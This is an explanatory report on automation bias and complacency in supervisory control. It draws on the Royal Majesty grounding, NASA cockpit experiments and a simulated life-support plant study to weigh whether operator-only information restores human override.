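# Automation bias in supervisory control, and whether keeping information from the automation restores operator override

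## What supervisory control, override and automation bias mean

Supervisory control is work in which a machine runs a process and a person monitors it, sets its goals and intervenes when needed. Pilots, ships' officers and power station operators all do this work. Part of the person's job is to catch the machine's mistakes, but people often miss them, even with contrary evidence in front of them. One form of this failure is automation bias, which means using automated advice as a substitute for seeking and weighing other evidence. A proposed remedy is to keep some relevant information from the automation and leave it with the operator, who then has a reason to check the automation's advice and sometimes override it.

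### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts. Its officers believed they were in the shipping lane, some 17 miles away. No one was injured, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. These details come from the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

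About 52 minutes after the ship left port, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose at the connector. Without satellite data, the receiver fell back on dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its last known position, speed and compass heading, with no correction for wind or current. The wind and sea came from the east-northeast and pushed the ship steadily off course to the west. The autopilot kept steering by the receiver's position, and nobody noticed the error for about 34 hours.

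The GPS receiver chirped for one second and displayed the letters DR and SOL on a three-inch-high screen in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch normally sat. It also flagged its data as invalid, but the manufacturer of the autopilot had not programmed it to read the flag. The autopilot had a loud alarm, which sounded if its own dead-reckoning position differed from the receiver's position by more than 200 metres. Once the cable had failed, both positions came from the same compass and speed log, so they were almost identical and the alarm did not sound before the ship reached the shoal.

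The ship also carried a receiver for Loran-C, a land-based radio navigation system, and after the grounding it showed the correct position. The second officer, who had the last watch, thought of Loran-C as a backup in case the GPS failed, and did not check it. The chief officer, on the watch before, testified that he had compared the two receivers at 5 and 6 pm and found them about a mile apart. That is hard to reconcile with the ship's actual position, which by then must have been well over ten miles off its track. The NTSB concluded that nobody was making deliberate cross-checks. The officers did plot the ship's position by hand every hour, as the master required, but they took the coordinates from the GPS, so the plot had to agree with the electronic map.

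At about 6.45 pm the chief officer picked up a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the shipping lane. He could not see it for the glare of the setting sun and assumed it was the right buoy, but it was probably a different one, marking a wreck 17 miles to the west. The second officer never found the next buoy in the lane but told the master that he had seen it. He explained later that he had checked the GPS and was on track, and that perhaps the radar had not reflected the buoy. During his watch the lookouts reported a yellow light, several high red lights (on Nantucket, not normally visible from the lane) and finally blue and white water dead ahead. He acknowledged the reports but did nothing about them. The depth sounder could have alerted him perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding, but its alarm was still at the harbour setting of zero metres instead of the usual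 three.

The NTSB attributed the accident to the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge, poor training, deficiencies in the design of the system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the cues he had. It said the watch officers were "for all intents and purposes, sailing the map display".

### Supervising, overriding and failing to

*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, defines supervisory control in a strict and a broad sense. In the strict sense, the computer closes a control loop by itself. It senses the state of the process, acts, and senses the result, while a person sets it up and adjusts it from time to time. The Royal Majesty's autopilot worked like this. In the broad sense, the computer only has to stand between the person and the process,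 combining raw data into a display or turning a command into detailed actions. A computer that diagnoses a fault and recommends a repair fits only the broad sense.

They describe the supervisor's work as a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from the experience. On the Royal Majesty, the planning and instructing went well enough, but the monitoring failed. No one intervened until about 10.20 pm, when the ship suddenly veered and the second officer switched to manual steering, five minutes before it grounded.

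An override is an intervention in which the operator rejects the automation's advice or takes over its action. The simplest example in Sheridan and Hennessy is a lift operator who sees a passenger about to step in while the doors are closing and presses "door open". The relay that closes the doors presumably operates whether or not a passenger is there. The passenger's presence is therefore operator-only information, meaning information relevant to the decision that the operator has and the automation lacks, by design or by accident.

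An override is correct only if the automation was wrong, and finding that out takes verification, which means checking the automation's advice against other sources before acting on it. Failure to verify is commonly called complacency or automation bias, and the two terms overlap. Complacency is monitoring the automation less than the task requires, so that the operator misses its failures or notices them late. Reading coordinates off the GPS every hour without seeing the letters DR beside them is an example. Automation bias has more to do with how the operator weighs evidence than with attention. The second officer knew that a buoy was missing, which was a reason to doubt the GPS, but he relied on the GPS anyway.

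The resulting errors are of two kinds. An omission error is a failure to act because the automation gave no alert. The officers made a very long one because they trusted their position alarm, which stayed silent. A commission error is following wrong advice from the automation. The chief officer did something close to this when he identified the buoy from a false position on the map display, though a display is not quite a recommendation. The flight experiments address how often trained people make each error.

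Operators can also check too much. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that an operator's behaviour depends on how trustworthy the system seems, whatever its actual trustworthiness. An operator who trusts it too little may spend a great deal of time checking low-level functions, or end up doing the job by hand. A large part of the problem on the Royal Majesty was that relying on the GPS was reasonable most of the time, since it had been reliable for more than three years.

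### How much the machine does

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different level, from fully manual to fully automatic. The degree of automation is how much of this sequence the machine performs.

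On the Royal Majesty, the automation did nearly all of the work. The receiver acquired a position, and the autopilot compared it with the programmed track, selected a correction and moved the rudder. If the system had stopped after the analysis and only displayed the ship's distance from its track, an officer would have had to steer and would have been more involved in the ship's progress. But an officer who believed the display would have steered the same wrong course. Lowering the degree of automation gives the operator more chances to catch an error but does not provide any reason to suspect one.

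Overriding the automation also differs by stage. An operator can override a machine that only recommends by declining the recommendation, but has to interrupt a machine that acts, usually under time pressure. Jamieson and Skraaning, in a reply to another researcher, doubt that models of this kind describe how operators behave in complex systems, so it is safer to use the four stages to describe automation than to predict what operators will do.

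### Why more overrides can be better or worse

For any single piece of advice there are four possible outcomes.

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct acceptance | Disuse (an unnecessary override) |
| Advice is wrong | Misuse (a commission error) | Correct override |

The table can also include alarms that stay silent. If the operator takes silence as advice that nothing is wrong, an omission error belongs in the same cell as misuse.

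An override count combines rejections of wrong recommendations, which are what a supervisor is there to make, with rejections of right ones, which are mistakes. In an invented example, a computer gives 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong, and the right action follows whenever the operator rejects a wrong one. An operator who rejects only two, both of them wrong, gets 92 cases right. After a change to the display, the operator rejects ten. If eight of the ten were wrong, the score rises to 96, but if only one was wrong, it falls to 82. The override rate rises from 2 to 10 per cent in both cases, so a manager who looked only at that rate could not tell whether the operator's decisions had improved.

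A better measure is the correct rejection rate, the share of wrong recommendations that the operator rejects. It is 80 per cent in the good case and 10 per cent in the bad one. But an operator can raise this rate by rejecting more of everything. An operator who tosses a coin over each recommendation will reject about half of the wrong ones, compared with 20 per cent for the operator who started out with two rejections. The coin-tossing operator will also reject about 45 good recommendations, and the score will fall to 50.

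Discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong, is different from response bias, a general tendency to accept or reject advice. The coin-tosser has no discrimination and is just much more ready to reject advice. A remedy that only makes operators more suspicious also increases rejection without improving discrimination, though to a lesser degree. Whether it helps depends on how often the automation is wrong and how serious each kind of mistake is. Operator-only information is meant to improve discrimination by giving the operator something to judge the advice against.

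### What "withholding information" can mean

The phrase can name three different practices, and arguments about one of them often do not apply to the others.

This report examines keeping information from the automation. This happened unintentionally on the Royal Majesty. The ship's autopilot accepted position data from only one receiver at a time, and the crew normally selected GPS, so only the officers had the Loran-C position.

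An alternative remedy is to keep the automation's advice from the operator, usually for a limited time. On a ship's bridge, the officer could work out the ship's position from Loran-C and landmarks before looking at the electronic map. This protects the officer's own first judgement, even though the automation may have all the data on board.

Keeping facts about the automation from the operator usually makes intervention harder. When the GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, the positions on the central console changed from measurements to estimates, and nothing on the console showed the difference. An officer looking at it had no reason to ask whether the receiver was still using satellites.

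The officers on the Royal Majesty had information that the autopilot lacked, but they also lacked information about the autopilot, so the accident is a poor test of the effect of operator-only information by itself. If the console had displayed a large "dead reckoning" sign, the same officers might well have walked over to check the Loran-C.

### The claim as four premises

The claim that operator-only information restores override depends on four things being true:

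1. The operator knows something relevant that the automation lacks.
2. The operator notices when it matters.
3. The operator weighs it correctly against the automation's advice.
4. The result is better than it would be if the automation had the information as well.

The Loran-C position was available to the officers throughout the voyage, but the first premise holds only if someone looks at the reading. The second officer did know about the missing buoy and the lights. He did not treat the lights as bearing on his position, so the second premise failed, and he explained the buoy away, so the third failed. One accident can show that these failures happen, but not how often they do. Investigators write reports about groundings, but not about voyages on which an officer glances at the Loran-C, finds a discrepancy and corrects the course.

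The fourth premise is the easiest to skip in discussions of human oversight. The NTSB found that the accident might have been avoided if the autopilot had compared the two receivers and sounded an alarm when they disagreed. It recommended that manufacturers build systems that way, which means giving the automation the information. The alarm would have needed a fairly loose limit at the start of the voyage, because Loran-C was less accurate around Bermuda, where the navigator expected the receivers to differ by half a mile to a mile, than near the American coast, where he expected about 500 metres. It would also have shown only that the receivers disagreed, so an officer would still have had to decide which one to believe. But an error of 15 miles would have set off an alarm with any sensible limit.

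The autopilot's manufacturer had gone further in its manual, warning that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that performed faultlessly, and suggesting that the next stage of development should be to automate the supervision too. That would have been feasible for a second radio receiver but not for what the lookouts saw, because the autopilot had no input for red lights or for blue and white water. That evidence could change the ship's course only if an officer acted on it.

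## Missed failures and wrong advice followed: the flight studies

In the 1990s, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center and at American universities tried to measure how often people act on evidence that the automation is wrong. They put pilots and students in front of simulated cockpit instruments, made the automation fail at chosen moments, and counted how often participants missed the failure or followed the wrong advice.

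### Pilots and engine warnings

One of the best-known results is also one of the hardest to evaluate. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, had crews deal with an engine shutdown in a simulator using either a paper or an electronic checklist. By the usual account, 75 per cent of the pilots with an automated checklist shut down the wrong engine, against 25 per cent of those with paper. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, write that the checklist advised shutting down the engine that was not on fire, and that most pilots complied although other cockpit indicators contradicted it. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives the same percentages but says only that the crews shut down "an engine", so the mistake might have been less obvious.

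The percentages probably come from very few crews. *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) describes a NASA simulator trial in which twelve crews from one airline used a paper checklist or one of two electronic ones. One electronic version required the crew to acknowledge each item, and the other detected completed items and marked them off automatically. If this was the same simulation, as seems likely, and each checklist went to four crews, then 75 and 25 per cent are three crews and one crew. If four of those eight crews would have made the mistake with either checklist, randomly dividing the eight into two groups of four would still produce a split at least that uneven about half the time, so the 1992 result alone is weak evidence that the checklist made the difference.

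Mosier and colleagues also compared crews who worked from a checklist with crews who carried out the steps from memory. They concluded that working from memory, like using the automated checklist, discouraged crews from gathering information. So crews can apparently stop looking at their instruments even without a computer to rely on.

In a later study by the same group, *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested a small number of pilots who flew "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. The pilots flew a simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. They missed about 55 per cent of the events that called for action but triggered no alert from the automation. The engine warning system also falsely reported a fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots during preparation that they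 had five other indicators of an engine fire, but every pilot shut down an engine anyway (Aviation Today reports virtually every pilot).

On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the warning message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They did not share the view that shutting it down is safer because ignoring a real fire is much worse than losing the use of a healthy engine. They knew the right procedure and did not follow it, although a questionnaire allows more time for thought than a fire warning.

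When the pilots described how they had reached their decision, 67 per cent of them recalled supporting signs of fire that had not been there. This makes it difficult to work out what went wrong. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which a person follows the automation without consulting evidence that contradicts it, from strong automation bias, in which the person knows of the evidence and follows the automation anyway. A remedy for weak bias has to get people to check the evidence, while a remedy for strong bias has to change how much weight they give it. A pilot who remembers a temperature reading that never appeared may have skipped the check and filled in the gap later, or may have glanced at the gauge and seen what he expected to see, and asking him will not settle which. The same problem affects accident inquiries. The chief officer of the Royal Majesty testified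 that he had compared the two receivers, and although the comparison can hardly have come out as he said, he may not have been lying.

The 1998 study had no group flying without automation, so it could not measure how many of the same events the pilots would have missed with ordinary instruments. Jovchevski and colleagues cite it as finding that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones.

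### The same events with and without an aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made the missing comparison in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), though with 80 students instead of pilots. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes the experiment in detail. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, the task that required the most constant attention. They also had to watch a map and gauges, and press the right button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint or a gauge entered its red zone. There were 100 such events over eight trials of about eight minutes each.

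Half of the students also had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong directive on another six. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the map and gauges were always accurate.

Students without an aid responded to about 97 per cent of the six events that the aid missed, and students with one responded to about 59 per cent. (The discussion in Skitka's report states 65 per cent, but its average of 2.44 misses out of six gives 59 per cent.) The scoring was lenient, since any response, even pressing the wrong button, counted as noticing the event. The students with the aid also followed about 65 per cent of its wrong directives. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six, and only one followed none.

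These students relied on the aid when the gauges on the same screen contradicted it, even though they estimated that it was only about 82 per cent reliable. Its actual reliability was 94 per cent, both in announcing events and in giving correct directives. Students who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility for the monitoring tended to make more errors of both kinds.

And the aid still helped overall. The table gives the average number of correct responses.

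| What the aid did | Events | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right directive | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong directive | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Two of the entries (2.1 and 6.0) come from subtraction. Students with the aid gained about 11 correct responses where it was right and lost about six where it failed. If both rates held at other levels of reliability, the aid would stop helping overall once it failed on about one event in five. They probably would not hold, because people who see more failures may check more. The calculation also gives every event equal weight, which is reasonable for button presses but not for engine fires. Still, it shows that an aid can be useful despite a large automation bias, so evidence that people miss its failures is not by itself a reason to remove it.

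The experiment gives better evidence about omission errors than about commission errors, because both groups faced the same six unannounced events, but students without an aid had no wrong directives to follow. To show that people defer to computers in particular, the experimenters would have needed a third group with a human assistant who gave the same bad instructions. The students also had little time compared with the officers of the Royal Majesty, who had 34 hours. A gauge returned to its normal range after ten seconds if nobody responded, so a student who looked up late could no longer see the abnormal reading.

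### How often the automation fails

An aid that fails on 12 per cent of events is much less reliable than anything an airline would install. It's not obvious which way this biases the results. Frequent failures might make people more suspicious of the aid than they would be in a real cockpit, in which case the laboratory results understate the problem.

In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) varied the pattern of failures. Forty volunteers took part in two experiments with a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. In the first, they steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and dealt with malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunctions the system missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers, either high or low, and switched between high and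 low every ten minutes for others.

People using automation with constant reliability detected 33 per cent of its failures, while people using automation with varying reliability detected 82 per cent. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. In the second experiment, people had only the engine gauges to watch, and they detected nearly all the failures whether reliability varied or not.

So the failures were not hard to see. People missed them when they had other work to do and the automation behaved consistently, as engineers normally intend. The result suggests that occasional periods of unreliability keep operators attentive, but nobody would make a real autopilot unreliable for half of every flight to get this benefit. Having only one task does not guarantee good checking in other settings either. A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Jovchevski and colleagues summarise, found automation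 bias in medical work such as reading electrocardiograms, even when people had nothing else to attend to.

The failure rate was still artificially high, since even the highly reliable system missed about one malfunction in eight. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, addressed this by having the automation fail only once in a session. When people also had other tasks, many of them missed the failure, and they were more likely to miss it late in the session than early. This design is much closer to conditions on a ship or an aircraft, where the first failure may come after years of good service. The result suggests that the earlier findings were not just a product of frequent failures, though the estimates are rougher because each person contributes only one hit or miss.

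### A second person, a warning and accountability

Airliners have two pilots partly so that one can catch what the other misses. The Skitka and Mosier group tested whether a second person reduces automation bias, using 144 students and the same kind of simulation. Skitka reports that 48 worked alone and the other 96 formed two-person crews. In each crew, the "pilot" steered and pressed all the buttons. Both members were responsible for monitoring, but the "co-pilot" also had a sheet of 75 multiplication problems to stand in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

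The second person made no significant difference to either kind of error. Across all conditions, participants missed about 31 per cent of the events that the aid failed to announce and followed about 54 per cent of its wrong directives. If two people each missed 31 per cent of events independently, both would miss only about 10 per cent of the same events. Real crews would not be fully independent, since some events are harder to spot than others, but two people watching the gauges should still miss fewer events than one.

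Perhaps the co-pilots were busy with their arithmetic, or each student left the monitoring to the other. The second would be an example of social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone. The students had also not trained together as a crew, as airline pilots do. A parallel NASA simulation with professional crews also found automation bias, but no pilots flew alone for comparison, so it does not show whether trained crews do better than individuals.

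The student experiment also tested three forms of instruction. One group was told that they could check the aid's directives against the gauges and the map, and another that they must. A third group was also ordered to verify every directive, and was taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half the participants saw the word "Verify" beside each directive on the screen. This prompt made no difference, and the order to verify did not produce a significant improvement either.

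Explaining the errors did help students resist wrong advice. Those who had heard about the errors followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong directives, compared with 3.8 for those told that they could check and 3.3 for those told that they must. But the explanation did not reduce omission errors, which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also report in the published version. This may be because an operator who receives a wrong directive at least knows when to look and roughly where. An event that the aid misses comes with no such cue, so even a student who knows about omission errors has to be looking at the right gauge at the right moment to catch it.

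The crew experiment measured only the two kinds of error, so it does not show whether hearing about automation bias made the students better at telling correct directives from wrong ones or just more willing to reject any directive.

Making people answer for their performance is another possible remedy. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) tested it on two populations in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* and, as the title suggests, thought it promising. Later results differ between pilots and students. In the 1998 pilot study, telling pilots that they would be accountable had no significant effect. But when Mosier and colleagues went back over the data, they found that pilots who *felt* accountable for their performance and their use of the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. This does not show that feeling accountable causes people to check.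 A conscientious pilot might do both, and a pilot who has just checked carefully might well report feeling more responsible.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, did find an effect in students, who made fewer errors when they were made accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. The difference may be that professional pilots already expect to answer for what they do in a simulator, so the instruction told them nothing new, whereas students participating for course credit may have had little reason to try hard. If so, accountability will reduce errors less in real cockpits than in the student laboratory.

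### Does "complacency" explain anything?

In *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel objected to much of the vocabulary that researchers use for these results. They argued that complacency is a folk model, a familiar label that seems to explain a problem but only renames it. The officer is said to have missed the failure because he was complacent, but the only evidence of his complacency is that he missed the failure. No observation could prove such an account wrong, and designers can't use it. Dekker and Hollnagel wanted researchers to break such labels down into specific, measurable behaviors.

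Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) replied in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* that researchers can measure each of these concepts separately from the performance it is supposed to explain, and can use it to make predictions that might fail. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) made a similar case for complacency in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, drawing partly on eye-tracking studies. If people who miss a failure also looked at the relevant display less often, then "monitoring less" is something an observer can record before the failure happens.

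The objection has force against the 1993 experiment taken alone, which recorded whether people detected failures but not where they were looking. Without that measurement, the label "complacency" adds little to the results. The results still identify conditions under which people miss failures, and another laboratory could test those conditions and find them wrong.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki (2000) pointed out in *Attention and Complacency* that showing somebody monitored *too little* requires a standard for how often they ought to look, as well as a measure of how often they did. An operator with three tasks and a reliable machine has good reason to check it only now and then, and will miss some failures even when dividing attention sensibly. The flight studies mostly lack such a standard. A missed gauge event in the student experiment might reflect neglect, or a reasonable decision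 to concentrate on the joystick. Following a wrong directive is harder to excuse this way, since the aid had just told the student to act and the gauge that contradicted it was on the same screen. Process control experiments provide more evidence about such cases, because some of them log which readings operators open before accepting the automation's diagnosis.

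## Why operators do not act on evidence against the automation

An operator who follows wrong advice may not have checked it. Some operators check, see that the evidence contradicts the automation, and decide that the automation is right anyway. Others look at the contradictory reading without taking it in. All of them make the same commission error, so researchers who record only the final decision cannot tell them apart.

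The officers of the Royal Majesty did something like each of these. The second officer did not check the Loran-C receiver and explained away the missing buoy. Officers who read coordinates off the GPS screen every hour apparently did not take in the letters DR beside them. Jovchevski and colleagues' division into weak and strong automation bias does not obviously cover this last failure, because the officers looked at the evidence but did not know what it showed.

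The right remedy depends on which of these happened. Operators who don't check need an easier check or a reason to make one. Another instrument does little for them unless its information reaches them without their looking for it, as the lookouts' reports reached the second officer. Operators who discount evidence need to know how far to rely on each source. More evidence could help them, particularly if they know that the automation lacks it and so cannot have taken it into account. Operators who look without seeing already have the evidence, and may miss what an extra reading shows too. They need something that makes them compare the reading with the diagnosis, perhaps a requirement to state the value they expect before they open it.

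### One wrong diagnosis in a simulated life-support plant

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports what people looked at before they accepted a wrong diagnosis. In the first experiment, 56 engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. The system controlled oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity automatically until a part such as a valve or sensor failed and an alarm came on. The student then had to identify which of nine possible malfunctions had occurred and send the matching repair order. The repair took 60 seconds, and until it was finished the student had to control the affected subsystem manually. Students also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appeared about twice a minute.

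The students first trained for four and a half hours, and all of them passed a test on diagnosing the faults. The researchers then randomly divided them into four groups of 14. One group worked without help throughout. The other three had a computer aid that displayed a diagnosis with each alarm. For one of these groups the aid did nothing more, for another it also listed the actions to take, and for the third it carried out those actions once the student confirmed them. The researchers told all three groups that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should check each diagnosis before sending a repair order.

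Every participant first diagnosed six faults by hand. The aid then ran for three 40-minute blocks, in which it diagnosed 18 faults correctly. Its 19th diagnosis was wrong.

| Help from the aid | Correct diagnoses by hand at the start | Students who misdiagnosed the critical fault |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 1 of 14 |
| Diagnosis | 86% | 6 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and list of actions | 81% | 7 of 14 |
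| Diagnosis, list and execution | 86% | 5 of 14 |

Between 35.7 and 50 per cent of each aided group followed the wrong diagnosis. The fault was not especially hard to diagnose, since 13 of the 14 students without an aid got it right. If the aid had made no difference, the chance of the unaided group making at most one of the 19 total errors would have been about 1 in 80.

The experiment provides much less evidence about the effect of the degree of automation. The numbers of people who erred with the three aids (five, six and seven) did not differ significantly, but groups this small could hide a fairly large effect. Manzey and colleagues also describe earlier experiments, with pilots in icing conditions and with command-and-control decisions, in which wrong advice did more harm when the aid recommended an action than when it only described the situation.

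The aid still helped overall. Students who used it diagnosed almost all of the other 18 faults correctly, compared with about 91 per cent for the unaided group over the same period. Counting the critical fault, students got roughly 18.6 of 19 diagnoses right with the aid and 17.3 without it, while a student who accepted all of the aid's diagnoses without checking would have got 18.

### How the researchers measured checking

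The readings stayed hidden until a student clicked on a tank, flow meter or graph, which then opened for ten seconds. In most control rooms an operator can glance across a panel, but hiding the readings let the researchers log every one that each student opened between the alarm and the repair order.

They also needed a standard to compare the log with, so they analysed the task and listed the readings relevant to each diagnosis and, among these, the ones necessary to confirm it beyond doubt. The simplest faults needed two readings, and faults of medium difficulty needed three or four. The hardest needed two readings and two deliberate interventions in the system, because two different malfunctions could produce the same readings. The main measure of verification was the share of these necessary steps that a student completed before sending the first repair order. The researchers also measured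 the time students took to send that order, but this is a cruder measure, since a student might be quick because of skill or because of skipped steps.

Students with an aid completed an average of 93.5 per cent of the necessary steps, and this figure did not change significantly over the three blocks. But they opened fewer and fewer of the relevant readings overall. This decline could mean that they were becoming careless or that they were learning to check efficiently. Manzey and colleagues favour the second interpretation, which seems right for a task where the extra readings added nothing essential.

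Students completed a smaller share of the necessary steps when checking was harder: 97.6 per cent for the simplest faults, 93.1 per cent for the medium ones and 91.1 per cent for the hardest. These figures are high, but a single missing step can leave a diagnosis ambiguous. If each omission were independent, students would complete about 95 per cent of the two-step checks for the simplest faults, but only about 69 per cent of the four-step checks for the hardest. The true figure for the hardest faults is probably higher, because the same student may have skipped several steps at once.

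The aid that carried out the repair actions had the largest effect on these hard checks. Students who used it generally opened the necessary readings but tended to skip the interventions. They were the only students who never had to operate the controls after sending a repair order, so they may have lost the habit of intervening.

### Most of those who erred had opened every reading

Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see the contradiction, and seven had left the check incomplete. The students who followed the wrong diagnosis and those who caught the error did not differ significantly in how completely they checked.

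While the aid was right, the students who later caught its error and those who missed it spent about the same time on each reading. When it was wrong, those who caught the error slowed down sharply, while the others kept their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the students who missed the error kept opening the readings, as their training required, but no longer paid attention to them. They compare this to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to see something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere. They doubt that the students misunderstood the readings, since all of them were well trained and the readings unambiguously contradicted the aid's diagnosis.

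An operator who expects a normal flow and sees a low one will stop to think about it, so the extra time spent looking may well be a result of noticing the contradiction rather than its cause. Telling operators to spend five seconds on every reading might only make their inattentive looks longer.

Some students may also have noticed the contradiction and dismissed it too quickly for the timing data to show. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had addressed this in a second experiment, reported in *Misuse of automation* (2010), by questioning students immediately after the decision. Of the 11 who followed a wrong diagnosis, six had checked incompletely, four had opened everything but could not report it correctly, and one knew of the contradiction. People do not always report accurately what they saw, as the pilots' false memories of a fire showed, but here the researchers could compare the answers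 with the log.

The two experiments produced only 29 errors, so these proportions are rough. They probably also depend on the setting. The researchers had told the students to check every diagnosis, and the readings were one click away. More of the errors may come from not checking at all when operators have no such instruction or the other instrument is in another room. Deliberate discounting may have been rare because a low flow reading is harder to explain away than a buoy missing from a radar screen.

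### Effort, trust, responsibility and other work

Saving effort is the simplest explanation for incomplete checks. It fits the drop in checking on harder faults and the speed of the students whose aid carried out the repair actions. Those students took 20.9 seconds on average to send the correct repair order, compared with 28.3 and 28.5 seconds in the other aided groups, although all three aids displayed the same diagnoses. But effort does not easily explain why 11 students opened everything and still followed the wrong diagnosis, since the only effort they had left to save was thinking about what they saw.

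Trust may explain why people do not make that last effort. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, describe trust as an attitude that affects how far people rely on automation. The best-known experiments on this used a simulated pasteurisation plant, in which operators could leave each of three controllers on automatic or take over by hand. They were based on the idea that operators weigh their trust in the automation against their confidence in themselves. An operator may therefore use a controller they trust only moderately if they expect to do worse by hand, or switch off one they trust more if they are confident of doing better.

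Lee's (1992) doctoral dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports four experiments with such a plant. The operators repeatedly rated their trust and self-confidence while faults came and went. A fault affected trust gradually, over several trials. A statistical model that included trust and self-confidence over time and each operator's individual bias accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 per cent of the variation in the use of the three controllers. In a further experiment with different faults, the result held, and the individual biases corresponded to people's general attitudes to automation.

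Those percentages are high, but they cannot be attributed to trust alone, because the model also included individual biases. The results are also partly correlational. Operators may use a controller because they trust it, or come to trust it after using it successfully. Lee also measured whether people handed over control, not whether they accepted a particular wrong diagnosis.

Monitoring is more relevant here. In Lee's fourth experiment, operators looked more often at automation they did not trust. Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, also found that operators monitored automation less when they trusted it more. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, repeated the Muir and Moray study with undergraduates and got different results, and FORRT's online catalogue of replications lists the attempt as failed. But the replication tested a different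 finding, that trust begins as faith and only later rests on dependability and predictability, so it does not refute the link between trust and monitoring, though it is a reason for some caution about the original study.

Students in the life-support experiment could reasonably have trusted the aid more than themselves. They had diagnosed about 85 per cent of the faults correctly by hand, then watched the aid get 18 in a row right. A student in that position might give an odd reading little thought. Still, 24 of the 42 students with an aid caught the error after the same run of correct diagnoses, so a good record alone does not make people stop paying attention.

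The evidence that operators pass responsibility to the machine is weaker. In the flight experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors, but this was only an association between questionnaire answers and performance. Students in the life-support experiment each made the diagnosis alone, so they had no colleague to leave the checking to. They might have regarded the diagnosis as the aid's decision and their own click as a formality, but a log of clicks cannot show whether they did.

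Competing tasks clearly matter in some settings, since people in the 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh caught nearly all the failures when they had nothing else to do. But being too busy cannot explain the errors in the life-support plant. Students with an aid reported a lower workload than those without one, who had the same side tasks and more work on each fault, yet almost all got the critical fault right. Other tasks may matter more because they take up spare attention. When the aid that carried out the repairs came on, its users immediately got better at recording carbon dioxide on time, perhaps partly because they gave less thought to the diagnoses. However, the results do not show that the students who kept the best records were the ones who missed the fault.

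### When it makes sense not to check

Moray and Inagaki objected that an operator who rarely checks a reliable machine may be doing the right thing. They added that calling the behaviour complacent blames the operator for what may be "the fault of poor systems design" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*).

An investigator who knows only that an operator missed an automation failure cannot tell whether the operator was careless. In an invented example, a machine gives wrong advice once in 1,000 cases. A check takes one minute and always reveals the error, and an error that gets through takes five hours to repair. Checking all 1,000 recommendations takes 1,000 minutes and saves 300 minutes of repair work, so an operator who wants to save time should check none of them. If the repair takes 50 hours instead, the same checks save 3,000 minutes and the operator should make all of them. In general,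 a check like this saves time on average if the probability of an error multiplied by the repair time is greater than the time the check takes. An operator who never checks misses the error in both cases, but skipping the checks is a mistake only in the second.

Investigators often use the label anyway. Aerossurance reports that the UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, reviewing accidents and incidents to track workers since 2005, found "complacency and over familiarity" in 75 per cent of them. In one near miss, near Doncaster in 2015, a team had walked back along the line with trains running, come to no harm, and assumed they could do it again after lunch. No automation was involved, but an operator who stops checking after a run of correct advice reasons similarly. The team were probably wrong to take the risk, and would have been even if no train had come, because being hit by a train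 is so much worse than the inconvenience of stopping the traffic.

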